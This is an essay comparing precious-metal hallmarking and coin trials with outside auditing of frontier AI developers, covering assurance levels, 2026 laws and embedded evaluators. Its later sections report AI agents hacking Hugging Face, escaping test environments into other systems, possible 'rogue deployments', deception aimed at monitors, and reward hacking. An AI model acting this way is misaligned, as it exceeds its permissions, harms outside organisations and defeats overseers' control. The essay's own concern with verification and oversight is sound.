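# What precious metal assay offices and coin trials teach about third-party verification of AI evaluations

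## Why outsiders came to test precious metals, and how the system works

In hallmarking, an outside office tests articles of gold, silver and other precious metals, then strikes a set of official marks on those that pass. English hallmarking dates from 1300. A related institution, the Trial of the Pyx, checks the coinage by having a jury periodically test sample coins that the Royal Mint has set aside from its output. Both exist because buyers cannot judge precious metal by looking at it, and makers profit from using less of it.

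Artificial intelligence now presents a similar difficulty. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run AI evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Customers and governments mostly cannot repeat those tests. An alloy is far simpler to test than an AI model, and the old rules will not carry over unchanged. But over seven centuries, goldsmiths, mints and kings learned how people get round an outside check, and much of what they learned concerns money and incentives, which have changed less than the technology.

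### The buyer's problem

Pure silver is almost as soft as lead, so silversmiths harden it with copper. W. B.'s *A Touch-stone for Gold and Silver Wares* (1670s), a handbook for buyers, explains this practice and the cheating that developed around it. Because some base metal is legitimate, the buyer needs to know how much a piece contains. Fineness is the share of precious metal in parts per thousand; sterling silver is 925. The Assay Offices of Great Britain's *Hallmarking Guidance Notes* (2022) says that fineness cannot be detected by sight or touch, and the Sheffield Assay Office's *The Oldest Form of Consumer Protection* adds that even an expert can fail to detect it.

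A kilogram of tableware sold as 925 silver should contain 925 grams of silver. If the maker uses 900 silver instead, he keeps 25 grams of silver and replaces it with copper. In general, a maker who sells a mass *M* at a declared fineness *F* but works at a true fineness *f* saves *M* × (*F* − *f*) / 1000 of precious metal. The customer can't detect this by weighing the piece, because it still has the weight he paid for. The maker keeps under 3% of the silver due in each piece, but over a year a workshop that uses a tonne of alloy keeps 25 kilograms.

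There were also cruder frauds. The Goldsmiths' first royal charter, as British History Online summarises it, contained complaints about false bracelets and rings, and about tin vessels thinly coated with silver. Slight dilution is harder to detect, because the article is still mostly silver and wears much as it should.

Dilution also hurts the honest maker. W. B. describes a goldsmith who watches his neighbours draw off his customers with "deceitful Wares under colour of cheapness", and he thought many of the cheats had joined in reluctantly, to keep their trade. He was campaigning for a stricter law, so he may have exaggerated, but the argument doesn't depend on his account. If customers cannot tell 900 from 925, the maker who charges for the extra 25 grams just looks expensive, and he can match his rivals' prices only by matching their alloy. Honest goldsmiths therefore had a reason to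 want a test that customers would believe, which helps explain why a craft guild was willing to police its members.

### The English system from 1300 to 1973

Henry III made a first attempt to regulate goldsmiths in 1238, when he had the mayor and aldermen of London choose six of them to supervise the craft, according to the London Assay Office's *History of Hallmarking*. In 1300 his son Edward I went further, with a statute that set a minimum fineness for silver (sterling) and for gold (the "touch of Paris", 19.2 carats, or 800 parts per thousand). It required the guardians of the craft to go from shop to shop testing the work, and it forbade any silver vessel to leave the maker's hands until they had assayed it and struck it with a leopard's head. Checks were much more limited outside London. In the text that W. B. prints, one goldsmith from each town was to travel to London on behalf of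 the rest to have their standard confirmed.

These guardians were goldsmiths, and the Goldsmiths' Company's *Our History* treats the statute as the Company's first legal recognition. Its first royal charter, in 1327, gave it the right to enforce standards in the trade and authority over provincial goldsmiths.

A leopard's head showed that someone had tested a piece, but not who had made it. In 1363 Edward III required every master goldsmith to have his own mark. Under the ordinance, royal surveyors first tested the piece and struck the king's mark, and the goldsmith then added his, "for which he will answer".

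In 1478 Parliament made the Company liable for penalties when its Keeper of the Touch, the officer in charge of marking, passed bad work. The Company responded by hiring a salaried assayer to work at Goldsmiths' Hall. It also began to strike a date letter, which changed every year, so that anyone who later found a substandard cup could work out who was responsible for passing it. The main parts of the system were in place once there was a permanent office at the Hall, which is probably where the word "hallmark" comes from.

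France had done most of this earlier. In the 1260s Étienne Boileau, the king's provost in Paris, wrote down the rules of the city's guilds, including standards for gold and silver, and in 1275 Philip III prescribed marks for silver by royal decree. France introduced makers' marks in 1355, eight years before England, and date letters in 1427, about half a century before London.

London did not have a complete monopoly on assaying. An Act of 1423 named seven other towns, among them York, Norwich and Bristol, that were to have their own touch. In 1700–01, *An Act for appointing Wardens and Assay Masters for assaying Wrought Plate* provided for assay masters in York, Exeter, Bristol, Chester and Norwich, because goldsmiths far from the capital suffered "for want of Assayers in convenient Places". The Birmingham and Sheffield offices, created in May 1773, were therefore not the first in the provinces,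 although the Sheffield office's own history describes a London monopoly lasting almost 300 years. They were created, despite London's opposition, because manufacturers had begun making silver goods by machine and in large numbers.

By the twentieth century, hallmarking law was spread across many overlapping statutes. The Hallmarking Act 1973, in force from January 1975, replaced them all and extended hallmarking to platinum. Four assay offices remain, in London, Birmingham, Sheffield and Edinburgh. The number of articles they hallmark fell from 34.8 million in 2001 to 8 million in 2024, according to the British Hallmarking Council's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 December 2024*.

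Enforcement was looser than the statutes suggest. Nearly four centuries after Edward's statute, the test worked on the goods that reached the Hall, but many never did. In the 1670s the Company's wardens issued two orders, both of which W. B. reprints. They complained that goldsmiths were frequently selling buckles, sword hilts and other small wares below standard, and that some silver plate had never been brought to the Hall. They told every maker to strike his mark on a table in the assay office and enter his name and address in a book. In the second order, of January 1677, the wardens repeated these demands because goldsmiths had ignored them, and described many of the offenders as seemingly "incorrigible". The orders are better evidence than W. B.'s own complaints, since the wardens had no obvious motive to advertise their failure.

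### One ring, from workshop to shop

Suppose a London jeweller makes a batch of 4-gram wedding rings in 18-carat gold, which is 750 parts gold per thousand. A business may not describe an unhallmarked article as gold if it weighs 1 gram or more, apart from some exemptions for old and specialised goods. (The threshold for silver is 7.78 grams.) So the jeweller needs an assay office to hallmark the rings before they can be sold as gold.

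He begins by registering a sponsor's mark, a unique combination of two to five letters inside a shield. Registration costs £72 for ten years, according to the London Assay Office's *Hallmarking Steps*. People often call the sponsor's mark the maker's mark, but a retailer or importer can register one and put it on goods that somebody else made. The London Assay Office explains that the mark establishes who is responsible for the article.

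The jeweller sends the rings in a packet with a hallnote, a form on which he describes the articles and declares their metal and fineness. Each hallnote covers one metal at one fineness. If an article has several parts, he must send all the metal ones, even the pin of a brooch, presumably because a maker could otherwise submit a good piece of gold and attach something worse afterwards.

Staff at the office normally test only some of the rings in a packet, chosen at set rates based on statistical analysis. They use an X-ray instrument that measures the fineness in less than 30 seconds without damaging the metal. Occasionally they remove the surface layer to test the alloy beneath, or take a scraping for one of the older chemical methods. The London Assay Office's *Our Hallmarking Methods* also states that if a sample fails, staff test every article in the packet and sort them by their true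 fineness, for which the office may charge extra. A jeweller who does not want to pay the extra charge can have the packet returned unmarked, but still owes the original fee.

The office has the right to destroy articles that fall short of their declared standard but now rarely does so, according to the London Assay Office's *What will happen if I don't get my work hallmarked?*; it can usually mark them at a lower standard. If a jeweller declares rings as 750 and they test at 700, the office could mark them as 585, the next legal standard down.

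If the sample passes, the office marks the whole packet. A worker strikes the marks inside each band with a curved punch, or a laser burns them in. London applies five marks: the sponsor's mark, a traditional symbol for the metal, the fineness number 750, the leopard's head of the London office and the date letter. Since 1999 the law has required only the sponsor's mark, the fineness and the office. The jeweller pays before he gets the rings back. The office typically returns them in five to ten working days, or can return a few items within an hour at a higher price.

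A customer who buys one of these rings may well be wearing one that nobody tested. The office tested some of its neighbours, and the mark rests on the inference from them to the rest of the packet. (Second-hand goods of unknown origin are different, and there the office checks each piece.)

Jewellers must display an official notice in the shop that pictures the marks and directs worried customers to the local trading standards authority. The British Hallmarking Council's current version is headed *Ask if it's hallmarked* (2025). The main offence is one of description, such as calling an unmarked ring gold. The law also forbids anyone to alter or add to a new hallmarked article without an assay office's written consent, since the customer might otherwise buy something different from what the office tested.

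### Testing before sale, and trial by sample

Coins are exempt from hallmarking and are checked by sample instead. The Mint sets a few coins aside and puts the rest into circulation, and a jury later tests the sample against the official standard. Goldsmiths have carried out this test, the Trial of the Pyx, since the thirteenth century, according to the Goldsmiths' Company's *History of the Company*, and the London office still analyses the Mint's coins for purity, weight and size.

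Both designs rely on samples. In hallmarking, the assay office samples every packet and holds the goods until it has the result. A coin trial takes one sample from a long run of production, and most of those coins are already in circulation when the jury meets.

The number of producers probably explains much of this. The Goldsmiths' Company's *The London Assay Office* reports more than 10,000 active sponsors' marks on the London register. An office can hardly know the habits of that many firms, so it checks what each one sends in. The Mint was a single producer, run by a master under an indenture, his contract with the Crown. When Parliament tightened the rules for goldsmiths in 1423, it left an offending Mint master to be punished under the terms of that indenture. Cost also favors this arrangement. Hallmarking costs more as the number of packets rises, and every packet has to travel and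 wait, while a trial costs about the same however many coins the Mint has struck.

How severe the penalty must be depends on when the test happens. An office that catches a bad packet stops the fraud before the maker has gained anything, so it can punish him leniently. A trial comes after the gain, so it needs a penalty large enough to deter the fraud. Suppose a mint master can save £1,000 by striking coins slightly below standard, and the trial has a one in four chance of exposing him. For the fraud to be unprofitable on average, he must lose more than £4,000 if exposed, which is the gain divided by the chance of detection. If the chance falls to one in twenty, he must lose more than £20,000. These figures are invented, but the relation is general, so a trial that is rare or easy to cheat needs a severe penalty.

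AI developers could face either design. Evaluating a model before release corresponds to hallmarking, while a periodic AI audit, meaning an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices, is closer to a coin trial. Trials are workable for frontier AI because it has few producers, as coinage did. But a developer cannot easily undo the effects of a model that people have already used or copied, which is a reason to test before release. Neither consideration clearly outweighs the other, and the two designs can be combined.

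They also give different people a reason to cheat. Under hallmarking, the maker can dilute his alloy and hope that the sample misses it, or avoid the office altogether. Avoiding the office became more tempting in 1720, when Parliament taxed silver plate, and a class of "duty dodgers" went to great lengths to keep their work from being properly marked. A forger skips the test and copies the stamp. The tester can let bad work through, for money or for a friend, and the Act of 1423 made a keeper of the touch forfeit double the value of any substandard silver harness he marked. A tester who is also in the trade has a reason to obstruct competitors too. According to W. B., a goldsmith could sue the wardens for refusing to mark good silver.

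In a coin trial the main suspect is the mint master, who handles the bullion and gains from every grain he holds back. If he can influence which coins are sampled, he has a reason to choose good ones. The jurors are outsiders to the Mint and presumably have less at stake, though a bribe or a wish to please the Crown could still sway them. The trial doesn't catch counterfeiters, because the sample comes only from the Mint's own production.

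The Crown could cheat too. In 1542, Henry VIII began debasing the coinage on his own authority by mixing in base metal. A jury that compared his coins with the standard he had ordered would have had to pass them.

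## Who checks frontier AI developers in 2026

The vocabulary for checking AI is looser than that of the gold and coin trades, which have separate names for an assay office and a coin-trial jury. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. It helps to separate four activities: a developer's evaluation of its own model, an outside body's evaluation of that model, an outside audit of the company's practices, and a test by a government institute.

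### Four kinds of check

Frontier developers test their own models, like a goldsmith vouching for his own alloy, and describe the results in a system card, a public document about a model's abilities and risks. Their staff have better access to the model than anyone else, but work for a company that wants to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work, or to approve a model early to meet a release date.

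In an outside evaluation, another organisation runs the tests. The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls its graph of the results the most watched measure of AI progress. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies how models behave. Outsiders are more credible than the developer's staff but usually see less. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most of them had the same access as any customer. They worked under confidential contracts and tested a model once, and the company might then change it without asking them to test it again.

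An audit covers the company as well as the model. When METR reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Anthropic provided unredacted internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a 2026 report, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and to a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

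Government institutes test models too, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In some of this work, the testers could read internal documents and the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a White House executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for certain developers to share models with the federal government before release. The government assesses these models for national security and cybersecurity risks.

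These government tests are the closest arrangement now in use to hallmarking, because a public body examines the product before the public gets it. But a developer can decline the test and release the model anyway, whereas a jeweller cannot sell a ring as gold without an assay office's mark.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, as in financial auditing. They would not leave the whole job to governments, which they think struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other bodies that might do this work, so their preference is not surprising. But the Goldsmiths' Company's authority over its own trade is a long precedent for it.

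### What counts as an audit, and how much it can prove

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, which may come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a test through the public product is not an audit in this sense, however good it is.

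The paper recommends that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It also recommends that auditors assess the company as a whole. A developer runs many models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship model may assess it correctly and still miss a riskier internal system.

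The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which measures how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favorable or unfavorable. For example, an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
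| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
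| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

As the levels rise, the auditor relies less on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. The paper gives an example of a conclusion at this level: three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations and checks that the model it is testing is the one customers are using. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying. Auditors could expect to catch most concealment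 only at AAL-3. At AAL-4 they would plan for a well-resourced company, or a country, that takes every opportunity to cheat.

An assay office starts from that kind of suspicion and tests the metal rather than trusting the jeweller's declared fineness, which is easy enough because the test is quick. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult for AI and AAL-4 was infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report among the first examples of AAL-1 work, but concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

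### Laws, bills and promises

As of early December 2026, no American measure in force requires frontier developers to submit to an outside check. Illinois has enacted a requirement for outside audits, but they do not begin until 2028.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check of developers | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None; developers publish a safety framework and report incidents | Disclosure only |
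| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | None; duties similar to SB 53 | Disclosure only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Periodic trial |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted 2026 | None; standards and a register for auditors | Rules for testers |
| Virginia Chapter 426 | Enacted 2026; report due 1 November 2026 | None; a study of whether to have a framework for auditors | Study only |
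| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; Commission's powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | European Commission may evaluate models | Inspection when the regulator chooses |
| White House order, June 2026 | In effect, voluntary | Government tests models that developers share | Before release, but cannot hold the goods |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed, voluntary | External auditor, hired by 31 December | Trial without a fixed date |
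| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, also an assessment at least every six months | Periodic trial |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are transparency laws that require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to FPF. The public still depends on the developer's own account under both laws, although the developer now has to put it in writing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the effective dates of these two laws and the Illinois law.

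Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that the law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for retaining and publishing results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2028 as the first year of audits. But FPF notes that Illinois has no system for licensing the auditors.

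California will register AI auditors, which Illinois will not do even though it will make audits compulsory. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the name in US bills and laws for outside bodies that assess AI developers. AB 1405 creates the register and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither measure requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified on both.

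Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and, if it recommended one, whether the state could license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition describes a similar House measure, HB 797, as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation, and expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. That expectation may be optimistic, since Chapter 426 allows the commission to recommend no framework.

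The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, backed by fines and limits on market access, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply with the Act. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover only information security. The Commission's power is more like a warden's right to enter a shop than a test that every product must pass or a regular trial.

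Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create two separate checks on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer, with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A "very large" one, with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

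This bill may never become law, and it lapses if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it passed in the last days of the session, developers would have a year to hire their first compliance auditors, so those audits would start at about the same time as the Illinois ones. Federal legislation could also remove state requirements. An earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. FPF analysed the draft and thought that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were among the most likely to be affected.

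### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down improving AI capabilities. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes Amodei's plan to verify a slowdown by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Under the commitment quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), each company would give a team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify the company's adherence to safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

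The case for embedding evaluators is that other tests come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have prevented an OpenAI agent from hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

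Hallmarking is a poor guide to when AI models should be checked. A substandard cup harms nobody while it sits in the workshop, so testing it just before sale is early enough. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it only internally. METR studied this danger in 2026 with the cooperation of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. It concluded that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to begin small "rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals, according to 80,000 Hours. Neither a test at release nor a yearly trial of released models would cover the period before release.

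Embedded evaluators sit beyond the hallmarking end of the scale because they can examine work in progress. The closest precedent is Edward I's statute of 1300, under which the guardians of the craft went from shop to shop. Embedded evaluators stay longer, for weeks or months.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had opened talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

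OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors, whom it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, in training, in tests and in internal use.
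- Transluce will spend six weeks on site. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training. It recently stress-tested the company's monitoring and has a preliminary agreement to assess it again.
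- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

It is doubtful whether this fulfils Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his offer of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for acting voluntarily and for its choice of assessors, but concludes that it has not kept the promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs, so an assessor who notices something odd elsewhere in the company may have no right to investigate it.

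Apollo's pilot matches AAL-2 in duration and has some of the access that level calls for, including training data, checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) and conversations with researchers. But Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. A finding that depends on OpenAI's attestation rests on the company's word, as at AAL-1. Transluce's six weeks on one set of evaluations can support only narrow conclusions, even if its access there is deep.

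Critics doubt that embedding can work even with full access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Embedding would provide that access, but he worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection also applies to the OpenAI pilots, because OpenAI too let the evaluators in by choice.

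The White House has since made outside auditing a broader commitment, though not a legal duty. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed an accord under which each company would run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Mascellino. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an invitation to "police yourselves".

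The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that all six companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee review by the same date. They have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

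## What the test measures, and against what standard

The six companies in the White House accord plan to hire their auditors a month before they set minimum standards for their safety controls. An assayer could not work in that order, because he needs a quantity to measure, a method of measuring it and a standard to compare the result with. Even with all three, skilled people can disagree about the result, as Isaac Newton and a jury of London goldsmiths did in 1710 over less than three parts of gold in a thousand.

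### Touchstone, fire and X-rays

The simplest traditional test uses a touchstone, which is a hard, dark, fine-grained stone. The assayer rubs the article on the stone to leave a streak of metal, and makes more streaks beside it with needles of known fineness. He compares the colours, often after applying acid, which attacks the poorer alloys more quickly. The test is fast and removes almost no metal, but it depends on his eye and on having the right needles, because two gold alloys of equal fineness differ in colour if one contains more silver and the other more copper. Newton, in a memorandum from his years at the Royal Mint transcribed by The Newton Project as *Of the assaying of Gold and Silver, the making of indented Triall-pieces*, accepts the touchstone as a cross-check but warns that it is "not to be depended upon alone".

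Fire assay relies on weight instead of colour. To test gold, the assayer:

1. Cuts or scrapes a small sample from the article and weighs it.
2. Adds silver and wraps the sample in lead. In other notes that The Newton Project has transcribed, Newton prescribes twice the gold's weight in silver, and three times the weight of the mixture in lead.
3. Heats the packet in a cupel, a porous cup traditionally made of bone ash. The lead melts and oxidises, carrying the copper and other base metals with it, and the cup absorbs most of the oxides. A bead of gold and silver remains.
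4. Hammers the bead into a thin strip and puts it in hot nitric acid, which dissolves the silver and leaves the gold. He pours off the acid and repeats the step with a slightly stronger one.
5. Weighs the gold.

Assayers add silver to the gold sample because acid cannot reach a small amount of silver surrounded by a lot of gold. An assayer testing silver can stop once the bead has formed, without using acid.

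The fineness is 1,000 times the final weight divided by the initial weight. A 250-milligram sample of 18-carat gold should leave 187.5 milligrams, and a sample that leaves 175 milligrams came from metal of 700 fineness.

The final weight is never quite right. According to 911Metallurgist's *Gold Bullion Assay Procedure*, a hotter fire makes the cup absorb more gold, long boiling lets the acid dissolve some, and the loss grows with the share of copper in the alloy. Assayers therefore put a check piece of known composition through the same fire and acid as the sample. If a check piece with 916.7 parts gold per thousand comes out at 916.2, the assayer adds 0.5 to his other results. 911Metallurgist's *Weighing Gold for Assay Checks & Proofs* dates the legal requirement for such checks at the Mint to the fourteenth century.

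Before assayers agreed on how to treat these losses, they could argue about what the legal standard meant. Sterling silver contains 11 ounces 2 pennyweight of silver in a 12-ounce pound, but the cupel absorbed about 2 pennyweight during the assay, so good sterling came out at 11 ounces. The wording of an indenture of 1560 seemed to require the full 11 ounces 2 pennyweight after the fire. According to ASCAS, a silver collectors' association, that reading meant silversmiths had to start with 11 ounces 4 pennyweight, or about 933 parts per thousand instead of 925. The Mint had returned to the old standard for coin by the 1580s, but the wardens at Goldsmiths' Hall still held silversmiths to the stricter reading. Both sides could do the assay but disagreed about whether the law referred to the weight of silver before or after the fire.

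Newton thought that a single gold assay was seldom off by more than a quarter of a grain. Pure gold is 24 carats, or 96 grains, so a quarter of a grain is 1/384 of the whole, or 2.6 parts per thousand. He believed that an assayer who averaged two or more assays could get within half of that. Later assayers did much better. *The life and work of Major Percy Alexander MacMahon* (2016) reports a trial in which single gold coins ranged from 916.51 to 916.94 parts per thousand, a spread that includes real differences between the coins. The jury also melted 127 sovereigns and 31 half-sovereigns into an ingot, which assayed at 916.66676 against a standard of 916.666…, though the scatter of the single coins hardly justifies that many decimals. Laboratories today generally expect repeat assays of ordinary yellow gold to agree within about half a part per thousand.

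Assay offices now test most articles with X-ray fluorescence, which is less accurate but far quicker. The instrument fires X-rays at the metal, atoms near the surface emit X-rays in response at energies characteristic of each element, and software calculates the proportions. On a clean, uniform alloy, the result is usually accurate to within a few parts per thousand. That is easily enough to tell 700 gold from 750, but it can leave a borderline piece in doubt.

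Its serious weakness is depth. Dong and Liu (2026), in *An Absolute Acoustic Readout of Plate Wave Speed for Bullion Authentication*, put the reach of the X-rays in a dense metal at tens of micrometres. If the gold plating is thicker than that, the instrument reports good gold whatever lies underneath, and a better instrument would not help. Weighing the piece in water to find its density will expose a copper core but not a tungsten one, because the densities of gold and tungsten differ by only 0.3%. Sound travels through the two metals very differently, however. From published constants, Dong and Liu calculate a wave speed of 2,240 metres per second in a gold plate and 4,813 in a tungsten one, so a coin with a tungsten core should ring at the wrong pitch. (They tried their own method on copper, silver and other metals, but not on gold.)

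A forger only has to match the properties that the buyer will check, so each additional test makes his job harder. Cutting into the piece exposes most forgeries, which is why assay offices sometimes remove the surface before testing, but not every piece can be cut. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, says the early Mint had to rely on samples partly because testing a coin's fineness destroyed the coin.

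### Newton and the plate of 1707

Coins had to match a trial plate, a thin sheet of metal of official fineness. According to the Royal Mint Museum's *Trial plate or ingot*, assayers cut samples from the plate and tested them alongside the coins. Any loss of metal in the fire should then affect both equally, provided the plate has the official fineness.

In the procedure described in Newton and the Mint's *The manner of making the standard Trial pieces*, the Lord Chancellor first asked the Goldsmiths' Company for the names of a competent jury, usually of 12 or more. The jurors swore an oath, alloyed eleven ounces of fine gold with one of copper, and cut the sheet into seven parts with indented edges. One part went to the Treasury at Westminster, two to the Mint, one to the Goldsmiths and three to Scotland. The matching edges proved that all seven parts came from the same sheet, which prevented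 anyone from quietly substituting a different piece, but they could not prove that the jury had made the sheet correctly.

Newton's quarrel with the goldsmiths began at the Trial of the Pyx on 21 August 1710. He had been Master of the Mint since Christmas 1699, according to the Royal Mint Museum's *Warden and then Master of the Royal Mint 1696-1727*. The jury compared his gold coins with a plate that goldsmiths had made in 1707, after the union of England and Scotland, and reported that the coins were a quarter of a grain worse than standard. Iliffe (2021), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, says that Newton and others complained so loudly that they were apparently ejected from the building.

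The shortfall had no legal consequence, because it was about 15 troy grains in a pound of gold and Newton's contract allowed a remedy (tolerance) of 40. The Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry* for his memorandum confirms that the coin passed, so *The Trial of Pyx* (Cook, 2024) is probably wrong to call Newton the last Master to be sanctioned. But Newton prided himself on exact coinage, and the verdict became the public record of his work.

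Newton answered that his coins were good and the plate was too fine. He assayed that plate and two older ones himself, many times by his own account. Three years later, on 7 August 1713, a jury tested all three plates. The Newton Project has transcribed the record of the result.

| Gold plate | Newton's assays | In parts per thousand | Jury of 1713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1660 | Standard | 916.7 | Standard |
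| 1688 | 1/6 of a grain too fine | 918.4 | Standard |
| 1707 | 5/12 of a grain too fine | 921.0 | Standard |

By Newton's figures, the 1707 plate was a quarter of a grain finer than the 1688 plate, exactly the shortfall the jury had reported in 1710. His coins would therefore have matched the older plate. If he was right, the gold in the coins was as fine as before, and the jury found a shortfall only because the reference plate had changed.

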